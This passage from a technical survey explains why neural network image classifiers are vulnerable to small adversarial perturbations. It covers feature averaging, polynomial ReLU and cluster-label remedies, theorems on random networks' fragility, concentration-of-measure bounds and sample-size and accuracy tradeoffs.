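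Frei and colleagues also compared the trained network with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. When the noise is small, both are accurate on new inputs, but fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier requires a change proportional to √d. The training set therefore contains enough information for a simple learner to find a robust boundary, so neither the task nor the sample explains why the network is fragile in this setting.

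A larger network would not help either, because Frei and colleagues' theorem applies at every width. Earlier proofs by Bubeck and Sellke suggested that fitting data smoothly may require many more parameters than fitting it at all, but having enough parameters for a robust solution doesn't ensure that gradient flow finds it.

### Why the neurons drift to the average

Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network is fragile but did not identify the function it computes. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness* proposed that, if training starts from very small weights, the network approaches a constant multiple of the averaging classifier A(x). The explanation lies in the first phase of training, when the neurons change direction but barely grow.

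While all the weights are tiny, the network's score is close to zero everywhere, so every training point has almost the same influence on the gradient. Consider a neuron whose output counts towards "plus". Its direction turns towards

the sum of yₖ·μₖ over all centres with μₖ·w > 0

where yₖ is +1 for a plus cluster and −1 for a minus cluster. The neuron turns away from minus centres until they no longer activate it. Each plus centre that activates it pulls with equal strength, however closely the neuron already points towards that centre.

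A neuron whose direction has cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 with three plus centres initially points mostly towards the first. But the combined pull on it is μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃, which weights the centres equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. In the second phase, the neurons keep their directions and grow until the network fits the data. In a simulation with 2,000 neurons and ten clusters, six plus and four minus, all the neurons that contributed much to the output pointed along one of the two class averages.

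Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for ordinary gradient descent in a slightly simpler network, with output weights fixed at equal positive and negative values. They call the effect feature averaging. After the first step, every plus training point activates every plus neuron, and every minus point activates every minus neuron. From then on, the logistic loss keeps the scores of all training points nearly equal, because a point with a lower score has a larger gradient and its score grows faster. Each cluster therefore contributes almost equally to every neuron of its class.

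Li and colleagues also avoided the slow convergence of the margin theorems by proving that the network is already fragile after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size.

More data of the same kind did not help. When Li and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000, the neurons still averaged the centres, as they did when the centres had unequal lengths or were slightly correlated. This averaging depended on small step sizes and small starting weights, so training with larger starting weights may end in a different function. However, Frei and colleagues' theorem implies that the eventual limit is still fragile.

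### An activation function that separates the clusters

Since the averaging comes from equal pulls, *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness* changed the activation function to make them unequal. A neuron with the polynomial ReLU computes

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x, so p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, a neuron responds much less to inputs poorly aligned with w.

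Early in training, the same factor appears in each centre's pull, which is now proportional to cos^(p−1). With p = 3, the three centres in the example pull in the proportions 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. The combined pull has a cosine of 0.92 with the first centre, compared with the neuron's 0.8, so the neuron turns towards that centre. This increases the first centre's share of the pull, and the neuron keeps turning until it points at that centre alone. Other neurons start closer to other centres, so a wide enough network has neurons pointing at every centre.

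The resulting classifier has the score

F(x) = sum of max(0, cₖ)^p over the plus clusters − the same sum over the minus clusters

and for p of at least 2 its robust radius at the centres is √2/2. The power matters here as well as during training. Suppose an ordinary ReLU network without biases had one neuron for each of the 12 plus and 8 minus centres. An attacker could lower one plus coordinate and raise all eight minus coordinates by 1/9 each, which would flip a plus centre after a step of only 0.33. Cubing the coordinates reduces 1/9 to about 0.0014, so many small changes no longer add up to a large one. In the robust ReLU networks of Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues, negative biases do the same job.

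Training stalls if p is too large, because each neuron then responds only to inputs that point almost exactly in its own direction, and its output and gradient vanish nearly everywhere.

The 2024 paper supported its account with a partial analysis and simulations. Min and Vidal then proved that, for any p above 2, gradient flow comes close to F(x) and so to the largest possible robust radius, with a gap that shrinks as the noise does. The proof uses squared error instead of logistic loss, the same number of training examples from every cluster, and very small starting weights. It also assumes that, for every centre, at least one neuron starts clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class. Random starting weights in high dimensions don't satisfy this condition, because they are almost orthogonal to every centre. In simulations, networks with random starting weights still reached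 the robust classifier, but more slowly.

Min and Vidal also trained several classifiers on 12 plus and 8 minus clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth tanh activation, and logistic regression were all fragile. The polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier.

In one of their comparisons, gradient descent found a fragile classifier when the division by ‖w‖^(p−1) was left out. Leaving it out doesn't change which functions the network can represent, because the output weights can make up for the missing factor. Even with the division, gradient descent found a fragile classifier when the starting weights had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.0001. All these networks could represent the same functions and had perfect accuracy on training sets drawn from the same distribution, so the difference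 in robustness came from the parameterization and the starting weights.

Large starting weights are harmful partly because the data varies little outside the directions of the centres, so training hardly corrects the weights there, as with the vertical weight in the two-point example. Min and Vidal cite a proof by Melamed and colleagues that two-layer ReLU networks have adversarial examples when they start from large weights and are trained on low-dimensional data.

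### Labels for each cluster

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but changed the labels. They trained a network to predict each input's cluster, then grouped its predictions into the original two classes. The network has one output per cluster, and a softmax turns these outputs into probabilities. The binary score is the total probability of the plus clusters minus that of the minus clusters.

They proved that gradient descent now makes each neuron point towards a single centre. The trained network is close to the nearest-cluster rule, and it withstands input changes as large as a fixed fraction of the distance between centres, however many clusters there are. No classifier can withstand changes more than a constant factor larger.

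It might seem that a network must learn each centre separately in order to tell the clusters apart. Li and colleagues gave a counterexample. Let the output for cluster j be

fⱼ(x) = max(0, (μⱼ + the sum of all centres in the same class as j)·x)

At a plus centre, the correct cluster's output is 2, every other plus cluster's output is 1 and every minus cluster's output is 0. The network therefore identifies every cluster correctly, but still relies heavily on the class averages. If the centres have length 1 and the predicted class is that of the cluster with the highest output, a step of length 2/√(K+6) is enough to change the label, where K is the number of clusters. This distance shrinks as K grows, and at K = 20 it is 0.39, compared with 0.71 for the nearest-cluster rule.

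Detailed labels thus allow both fragile and robust solutions, as the original labels did. They help because gradient descent picks a robust one when trained on them. Whether the algorithm's bias helps or harms robustness can therefore depend on the labels, which fits Vardi's observation that an implicit bias need not amount to a fixed weighting over classifiers.

Li and colleagues also compared training on cluster labels with adversarial training, using simulated data with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. The cluster centres were about 55 from the origin, and half the distance between two centres was about 39. Adversarial training worked best with attacks of length 40. It made the neurons more specific to individual clusters and the network much more robust, but training on cluster labels did slightly better on both.

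### Tests on digits and photographs

Real images don't form orthogonal clusters, but some tasks roughly resemble the theory, such as deciding whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, where each class contains five digits. After subtracting the average image, two MNIST images of the same digit are usually strongly positively correlated, while images of different digits are weakly or negatively correlated. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness* trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons on this task, using Adam and initial weights of the usual size. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly.

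The paper also trained the networks to recognise all ten digits, a task without hidden subclasses of the kind that the theory assumes. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Attack and size | Ordinary ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
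| l2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2, 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| l1, 5 | 50.0% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| l1, 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

The improvement is large and barely reduces ordinary accuracy. It also appears in all three norms, whereas in the previous section's linear examples a gain in one norm came with a loss in another.

There are two reasons for caution. The polynomial ReLU is very flat near zero, which can weaken attacks that follow the gradient. The l-infinity tests on the parity task used a standard gradient attack from Croce and Hein, and an attack designed for this activation might find more adversarial examples. The theory's mechanism also doesn't fully explain the result, because the neurons did not come to represent individual digits on the parity task. The network's hidden outputs did vary in many more independent directions than those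 of the ordinary network, which the paper conjectures is why it was more robust.

A further experiment used photographs from Caltech256, a collection of 256 object categories. A large network trained on another image collection, ImageNet, turned each photograph into a list of features, and the categories formed clear clusters in these features. Two-layer networks with 2,000 neurons then learned to sort the photographs, using these features, into ten groups, each combining several categories chosen arbitrarily. Both test accuracy and robustness increased with p. This setting favours the theory because the earlier network had already produced the clusters.

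Li and colleagues tested the effect of more detailed labels by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet18, a standard deep image network, on the two group labels and another on the original ten labels. They turned the ten-class network into a two-class one by adding its outputs within each group. They repeated the comparison on MNIST, grouping the digits into even and odd. In both cases, the network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy against l2 attacks than the one trained on two.

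To look for feature averaging directly, they also took a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer ReLU network, and trained only that network. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, each neuron had similar correlations with the average features of all five classes in its group. With ten labels, each neuron mostly matched a single class.

These experiments show that the theory's two remedies can also help outside its assumptions, but not that feature averaging is the main reason image classifiers are fragile. Ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels are easy to fool, so if averaging is the cause, it must involve patterns finer than the ten classes. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many meaningful local features into a single fragile one, but their experiments did not test this. Their result on detailed labels resembles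 one they cite from Sitawarin and colleagues, who made object recognition more robust by training on labels for the parts of each object.

### From orthogonal clusters to deep networks

All these theorems concern two-layer networks and l2 attacks. Min and Vidal's simulation with a four-layer network suggests that adding depth alone does not fix the problem, but there is no proof of this.

The theorems also require a very high dimension. With 20 exactly orthogonal clusters and noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, Frei and colleagues' stated condition holds only above about 240 million dimensions. Li and colleagues require the dimension to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. They describe their conditions as convenient rather than the tightest possible, and in their simulations feature averaging appeared with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions.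 The effect therefore probably occurs on a wider range of clustered data than the theorems cover. The theorems do not establish how often real data is clustered in this way.

The size of the effect also depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster per class, K is 2 and the averaging network's radius is 1/√2, the best possible. Averaging seriously reduces robustness only when each class contains many distinct subgroups that the network could treat separately.

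Both remedies also rely on knowing something about the data. Detailed labels require someone to identify the subgroups. The polynomial ReLU needs no such labels, but it suits this task because the Bayes-optimal classifier compares an input with individual cluster centres. The proofs give no reason to expect it to lead to the most robust boundary on data with another structure. Min and Vidal propose studying data that lies on several flat subspaces as a more realistic next case.

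## Proofs about untrained networks as samples from the prior

A neural network starts training with random weights, so an untrained network computes a random function. The architecture and the distribution of the starting weights determine how likely each function is, and these probabilities form a prior. Researchers can therefore study how robust this prior's typical classifiers are before training. Since 2020 they have proved that, for many architectures, changing an input by about 1/√d of its length is enough to flip the label, where d is the number of input coordinates. The same prior strongly favours simple functions, which seems at first to imply that its classifiers should be robust.

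*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez et al., 2018) describes the prior through the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function it produces. A function that many settings produce has high prior probability, even if the weights are drawn from a plain Gaussian. In very wide networks, each output is a sum of many small random terms, so the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and the architecture determines how strongly its values at different inputs correlate.

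### Why one small step flips the label

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest version of the argument. Their network has k hidden neurons:

f(x) = (a₁·ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖ·ψ(wₖ·x)) / √k

Here ψ is the activation function, each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random, and the coordinates of each wₗ are normal with variance 1/d. The input x has length √d, as it would if its d coordinates had a typical size of 1.

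The output f(x) is of order one. Each wₗ·x is a standard normal variable, and the random signs make the terms partly cancel, so f(x) is roughly normal with mean zero. Its variance is the average of ψ(z)² over a standard normal z, which is 1/2 for ReLU.

The gradient of f with respect to the input also has length of order one, and for ReLU its squared length is again close to 1/2. The gradient hardly changes near x, because a step of length 1 rotates an input of length √d by only about 1/√d radians, which switches few neurons on or off. When d = 3,072, about 0.6% of the neurons switch.

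Near x, the network is almost linear, with a typical output of 0.7 and a slope of 0.7. The boundary is about one unit away, and less than two units away in 95% of draws. Since the input has length √d, one unit is 1/√d of its length. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with d = 3,072, this is about 2%, up to constants that depend on the architecture. If the photograph's colour values have a typical size of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the step to the boundary has an l2 length of about 0.5, roughly the largest change the standard l2 test allows.

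A random linear classifier is just as fragile. Only about 1/√d of an input's length lies along a randomly chosen weight vector, so a step of that size along the vector cancels the score. A trained linear classifier can be much more robust if its weights, unlike random ones, line up with the difference between the classes.

Because the gradient is nearly constant, a single step along it finds an adversarial example. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that the same direction, a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, works for different inputs. They also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the classification in all 10,000 cases, and the step size needed did not grow with d or k. Deeper networks behaved the same way once d and k were somewhat larger.

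### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. Such layers preserve enough of the input's directions that the gradient cannot become very small anywhere near a typical input. Following the gradient therefore flips the label within a distance of about 1/√d times the input's length, up to logarithmic factors.

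Bubeck and colleagues' proof covers ReLU networks wider than the input, but only those with two layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Even with one hidden layer, its proof requires the smallest width to exceed the 240th power of a multiple of the logarithm of the largest width. The experiments with widths of about 50 suggest that the effect also occurs in far narrower networks.

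Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. This was hard to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, so they separated the part of the weights that the gradient depends on from the rest, which remains random. Their result also covers Gaussian processes, so making a network infinitely wide doesn't make its prior more robust.

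Depth affects whether a random network has adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width is likely to be almost constant over all inputs of a given length. Such a network has no adversarial examples among those inputs, but only because it gives them all the same label. Montanari and Wu point out that a deep network must still be fragile if it gives each label to a substantial share of the sphere of possible inputs, because in high dimensions almost every point on a sphere lies close to any region that covers a substantial share of it.

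This geometric fact applies to every classifier, trained or not, so the network's prior does not explain adversarial examples for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. But Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier is robust.

Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, whatever their width. The proof considers rotated copies of an input, made by applying the same rotation to the list of numbers, or channels, at every position. These rotations don't change the distribution of a random first layer's outputs. With an activation such as tanh, half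 of the rotated copies get each label, apart from ties, so nearly every copy must lie close to one with the opposite label. But the guaranteed distance depends on the number of channels, and a colour photograph has only three, which is too few for a useful bound.

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about 1/√d, with d now counting every coordinate of the input. They proved three facts that hold together with high probability:

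- The output at the input is at most a constant a.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3, so following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, enough to flip its sign. A single gradient step also flips the sign with probability at least 95%. The hard part is showing that a random convolution cannot stretch any input too much. The proof does this by splitting the input into frequencies, which a convolution treats separately.

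The theorem requires a fixed depth and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU but includes smooth versions of it. The number of channels can roughly double at most from one layer to the next, and must exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions. A standard photograph classifier, whose first layer turns three channels into dozens, violates both channel conditions.

There is also a limit to how fragile these priors are. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved that in very wide random networks the nearest boundary is usually at least about 1/√d of the input's length away, up to logarithmic factors. This holds in every lp norm, with the input's length measured in the same norm. Their guarantee covers convolutions, skip connections and pooling, which merges neighbouring positions. Pooling weakens the guarantee,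 so that reducing an image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 positions before the final layers makes the guaranteed distance four times smaller.

### Simple functions that are still easy to fool

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied random networks that classify strings of bits, and found that functions came up more often when their tables of labels compressed well. *Neural Redshift* (2024) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Random Networks are not Random Functions". These findings don't settle whether trained networks keep this bias.

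De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a version of the claim for wide networks and measured robustness at the same time. For ReLU networks on strings of n bits, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. If someone flips bits at random instead, the number needed grows in proportion to n, and simulations put it at about n/3. For strings of 784 bits, the length of an MNIST digit in black and white, the averages are:

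| Classifier | Random flips needed | Chosen flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from all possible functions | 2 | 1 |
| Random ReLU network | about 260 | about 4 |

The random network is much more robust than a uniformly random function by either measure. It is also about 60 times easier to fool with chosen flips than with random ones.

A rough calculation explains the gap. If the output is scaled to a typical size of 1, flipping one bit changes it by a random amount of typical size 2/√n, or 0.07 for 784 bits. The changes from random flips partly cancel, so h flips change the output by about 2√(h/n) in total, which reaches 1 only when h is about n/4. An attacker can instead pick the most damaging bit each time. The largest of n such changes is about √(8 ln n/n), or 0.26 for 784 bits, and the attacker's changes add up without cancelling, so about four flips are enough to reach 1.

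Random networks can therefore be both simple and fragile. A function can be simple in the sense that most changes to its input have little effect, but still have a few directions in which small effects accumulate. The same holds for continuous inputs. De Palma and colleagues proved that an input can usually move a constant fraction of its length along a direction fixed before the weights are drawn without crossing a decision boundary.

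"Simple" also means something narrower here than "easy to describe". The parity function, which gives whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, is easy to describe, but a random network is exponentially unlikely to compute it because flipping any bit changes its value. The strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on the activation function. With tanh and some scales of the starting weights, the number of flips needed to change the output can shrink exponentially as layers are added, although it still grows with n in the same way.

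### What training may leave unchanged

The prior's fragility matters in practice only if it survives training. If training sampled from the posterior, each trained network would be a random draw from the functions that fit the data. The comparison is plausible because most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy: it estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with suitable settings the points it visits approximate a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives a stricter condition for sampling the posterior: the noise must have the right strength, stay constant during training and be equal in all directions.

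The most direct evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), in which Mingard and colleagues studied functions instead of weights. They estimated how often SGD arrives at each function when it trains a network to zero error, and compared this with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. They found a close correlation across several architectures and datasets, and concluded that SGD is not the main source of a network's inductive bias, though the choice of optimiser has smaller effects.

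This evidence has an important gap for robustness, because an experiment can compare functions only by their labels on a finite set of inputs. Two networks that agree on all of those labels may still have boundaries at very different distances from the inputs, as the upright and tilted lines do. The close correlation is therefore compatible with the margin theorems, in which the training method has a large effect on robustness.

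The part of the prior that would survive training is easier to see in directions that the data leave free. Suppose that a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, that its starting weights have variance 1/3,072, and that all the data lies in a 72-dimensional subspace. Training determines only the part of the weight vector inside the subspace. Suppose this part has length 0.1 and gives some point a score of 1, so that on its own it would give the point a robust radius of 10. The starting weights in the remaining 3,000 dimensions form a random vector of length about 0.99, which changes no score on the data but reduces the radius to about 1.

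A posterior sample has this random component because the data provide no evidence about it. Gradient descent without weight decay also keeps it, just as it keeps the vertical weight in the two-point example. The most probable weight vector under the same posterior sets it to zero, which restores the radius to 10. Averaging the scores of many posterior samples, as a Bayesian neural network does, would also largely cancel it. The fragility in this example thus comes from keeping one random draw, even though the prior does not favor any tilt.

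De Palma and colleagues make a more general argument. Suppose the true labels come from a function drawn from the prior, and the learner samples a function from the posterior given some of those labels. Averaged over possible true functions, the learner's function is distributed exactly according to the prior. The typical distance from an input to the function's decision boundary is therefore the same as before training, regardless of the amount of training data.

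The assumption about the labels is strong because it would make the true function as fragile as the classifier, with classes that change after a 2% step. People usually give a photograph the same label after such a step, so their labels do not look like a typical draw from this prior.

### Trained networks are not typical draws

Each theorem allows a small share of exceptions, and the networks that fit a training set are a tiny share of the prior. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem allows exceptions with probability up to 5%. If a random network labelled ten training inputs like ten fair coin tosses, only about one draw in a thousand would get all ten right, so every draw that did could be an exception to the theorem.

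Bartlett and colleagues' bound goes further, because it allows the probability of exceptions, δ, to be very small. A smaller δ requires a longer step, whose length as a fraction of the input's is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/d). To cover networks that fit m coin-toss labels, δ must be smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, which makes that fraction proportional to √(m/d). A posterior sample would thus remain fragile when there are far fewer training points than dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, so the step allowed by the bound is longer than the input, and the bound doesn't show that a posterior sample is fragile.

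The data can also force a trained network to be more or less robust than a typical draw from the prior. De Palma and colleagues describe a network trained to report the last bit of a string, where flipping that bit always changes the output, whatever the prior. They expected trained networks to stay as robust as a typical draw when typical networks can do the task, because the prior gives such networks much more weight than unusual ones.

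Experiments with trained networks give mixed results. Daniely and Schacham scaled each MNIST image to a length of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. Most of the adversarial examples they found were a few units from the original image, while the theory for random networks suggests a distance of one unit.

De Palma and colleagues ran a similar test on black-and-white digits, with 400 trained networks that averaged 98.8% test accuracy. It took a little over four chosen bit flips to change a trained network's classification of a random bit string, about as many as for an untrained network. In a further set of 20 networks, it took about 10.5 flips to change the classification of a correctly classified test digit. Training had moved the decision boundary away from the digits and left its typical distance elsewhere almost unchanged, as the posterior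 account predicts.

Their later experiments used ordinary pixel values. On MNIST, trained and random networks had very similar distances to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distance by about a factor of three. Something in the data or the training must have caused that reduction, because the prior's fragility cannot account for it.

A similar distance to adversarial examples before and after training is also only weak evidence that the trained network inherited its fragility from the untrained one. Random networks are fragile because they are nearly linear around their inputs, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay that way. The earlier finding that trained networks are less linear in the attack direction than in random directions suggests that they may not.

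Changing the size of the starting weights is a sharper test of whether fragility is inherited, because smaller weights leave less randomness in the free directions. Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU networks behaved as expected if fragility is inherited. But feature averaging makes ordinary ReLU networks fragile even from very small starting weights, so removing the inherited randomness does not always make a network robust.

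## Tests of whether the data or the learner is at fault

The theorems on clustered data concern tasks in which an accurate and robust classifier exists, but real tasks may not have one. Several researchers have argued that high-dimensional data makes every accurate classifier fragile, or that robust classifiers need more data or larger networks than people normally use.

### Concentration of measure

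Points on a high-dimensional sphere tend to lie close to any large region, an example of concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* to derive an upper limit on the robustness of every possible classifier.

Suppose a classifier gives some class at most half of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The other classes then cover at least half. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points nearby, and the points within a distance ε of a half-sphere make up at least

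1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, that is 98.7%. If the inputs of the class are spread evenly over the sphere, at least 98.7% of them are therefore either misclassified already or within 0.05 of a different label. The shape of the decision boundary makes no difference.

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. For l2 attacks, the corresponding share for a class is at least

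1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the cube. If U = 1, a step of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs, whatever the dimension. For comparison, two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart. The theorem says much less about l-infinity attacks, because a change of 1 to every coordinate already spans the whole cube.

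The guarantee depends heavily on U. If a class fits inside a fraction e⁻ⁿ of the cube, U is at least eⁿ, and with n = 3,072 the formula gives no guarantee unless ε exceeds about 31.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the limit on density with a different assumption. They suppose that a generator turns a list z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image, and that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class takes up more than half of the images, then at least

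1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²))

of them lie within η of another possible output of the generator that has a different label. With η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, L = 1 and d = 1,000, a step of 2 compares with a typical image length of about 32. The images can lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, so confining them to a tiny volume is no escape. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many of their adversarial perturbations.

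Both theorems hold for any way of dividing the images, including the way people do it. If people's labels don't change under such small steps, the assumptions must be false for photographs. Fawzi and colleagues themselves conclude that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional z can describe natural images.

### Image classes fill little of the space

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone does not make classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies both the l2 norm of the image and the l2 change needed to defeat the best possible classifier by exactly b. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to a weakness in the training. Adversarially trained networks withstood changes about twice as large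 each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier.

Image content still matters. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 photographs, but the photographs were far easier to attack, whether or not the classifier had adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are more varied and therefore less concentrated, which would lower the best achievable robustness.

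Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if the data is concentrated, meaning that at least one class keeps most of its probability inside a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Concentration alone is not sufficient, because two such regions could lie next to each other. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

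In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the volume condition on photographs of food and vegetable seeds and on AI-generated images. They drew a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn). The average λ ranged from 0.80 to 1.28 across the three collections at 32 × 32 pixels, and from 2.27 to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With λ this large, the formula for the cube gives no guarantee for small attacks. The boxes may be too small, because many classes had only a few hundred original images and the rest were flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies. It is much harder to check whether the classes are also far enough apart.

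Although the theorem no longer applied, higher resolution still made attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks of four designs, with and without defences, on images from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They recorded the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the change needed fell between 64 and 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and over 20 for AI-generated images. The total l2 change needed rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. It would have had to rise by a factor of more than 6 to keep the change per value constant, because a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one.

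Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible, but a simple construction suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. A classifier could shrink a 256-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and then apply the 64-pixel network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so this classifier would be at least as robust by that measure as the 64-pixel network, with about the same accuracy. For the seeds, the best 64-pixel network withstood a mean squared change nine times as large as the best 256-pixel network did. A classifier for the larger images could therefore have been much more robust than the trained ones, though probably somewhat less accurate, since the low-resolution networks usually made more errors.

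### Sample size, accuracy and network size

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training set may have too few examples to learn it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points, normally distributed around opposite centres. In this model, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples proportional to √d, where d is the dimension.

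Noise in a classifier's weights adds up under attack. Suppose each data point has 10,000 coordinates, each with mean +1 or −1 depending on the class, and noise of standard deviation 5. The learner reverses the signs of the "minus" examples, then uses the average of all the training examples as its weight vector. With a single training example, the classifier is over 99.9% accurate, because the noise in 10,000 coordinates mostly cancels. But an l-infinity attack gains from every weight, including those that are mostly noise, so a change of 0.25 per coordinate brings a typical score to zero. With 100 examples, the noise in the weights is ten times smaller, and the attack needs a change of 0.99 per coordinate, close to the 1 needed against the best possible classifier.

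The lower limit on the number of examples holds for every learner, but it assumes that the learner knows nothing in advance about where the centres are. A learner whose prior favoured the right direction would need fewer examples. A lack of data and a poor prior are therefore partly the same explanation.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes a task where no amount of data helps. In a numerical version, one strong coordinate matches the label for 95% of inputs. Another 10,000 weak coordinates each have a mean of 0.03 for "plus" and −0.03 for "minus", with noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak coordinates is more accurate than using the strong one alone, at 99.9%.

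An l-infinity attack of 0.06 reverses the mean of every weak coordinate. A "plus" input with a correct strong coordinate then looks exactly like an unaltered "minus" input with an incorrect one. Inputs with this mismatch make up 5% of the unaltered data but 95% of the attacked data. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data can mislabel at most a fifth of the mismatched inputs there, so it labels at most 19% of the attacked inputs correctly. The classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The prior can affect which of these two classifiers is learned, but no prior can produce a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data and 95% accurate under attack.

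*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) attributes the limit on robustness to the network instead. If a network with p parameters fits n training points with noisy labels more closely than the true function does, then for inputs of length about 1 in d dimensions, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least roughly √(nd/p). A network can fit the data with n parameters, but it needs about nd to fit the data smoothly, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust training needs larger networks.

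The law assumes noisy labels, weights of moderate size, and inputs that are spread out in the way the concentration theorems require. It limits only the function's steepest slope, so it doesn't show that typical inputs are close to the decision boundary. A large enough network can still learn a fragile function, as the networks trained on clustered data did.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

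The most influential argument that the data is responsible comes from an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that photographs contain many patterns like the weak coordinates above, which people do not notice but which do predict the class.

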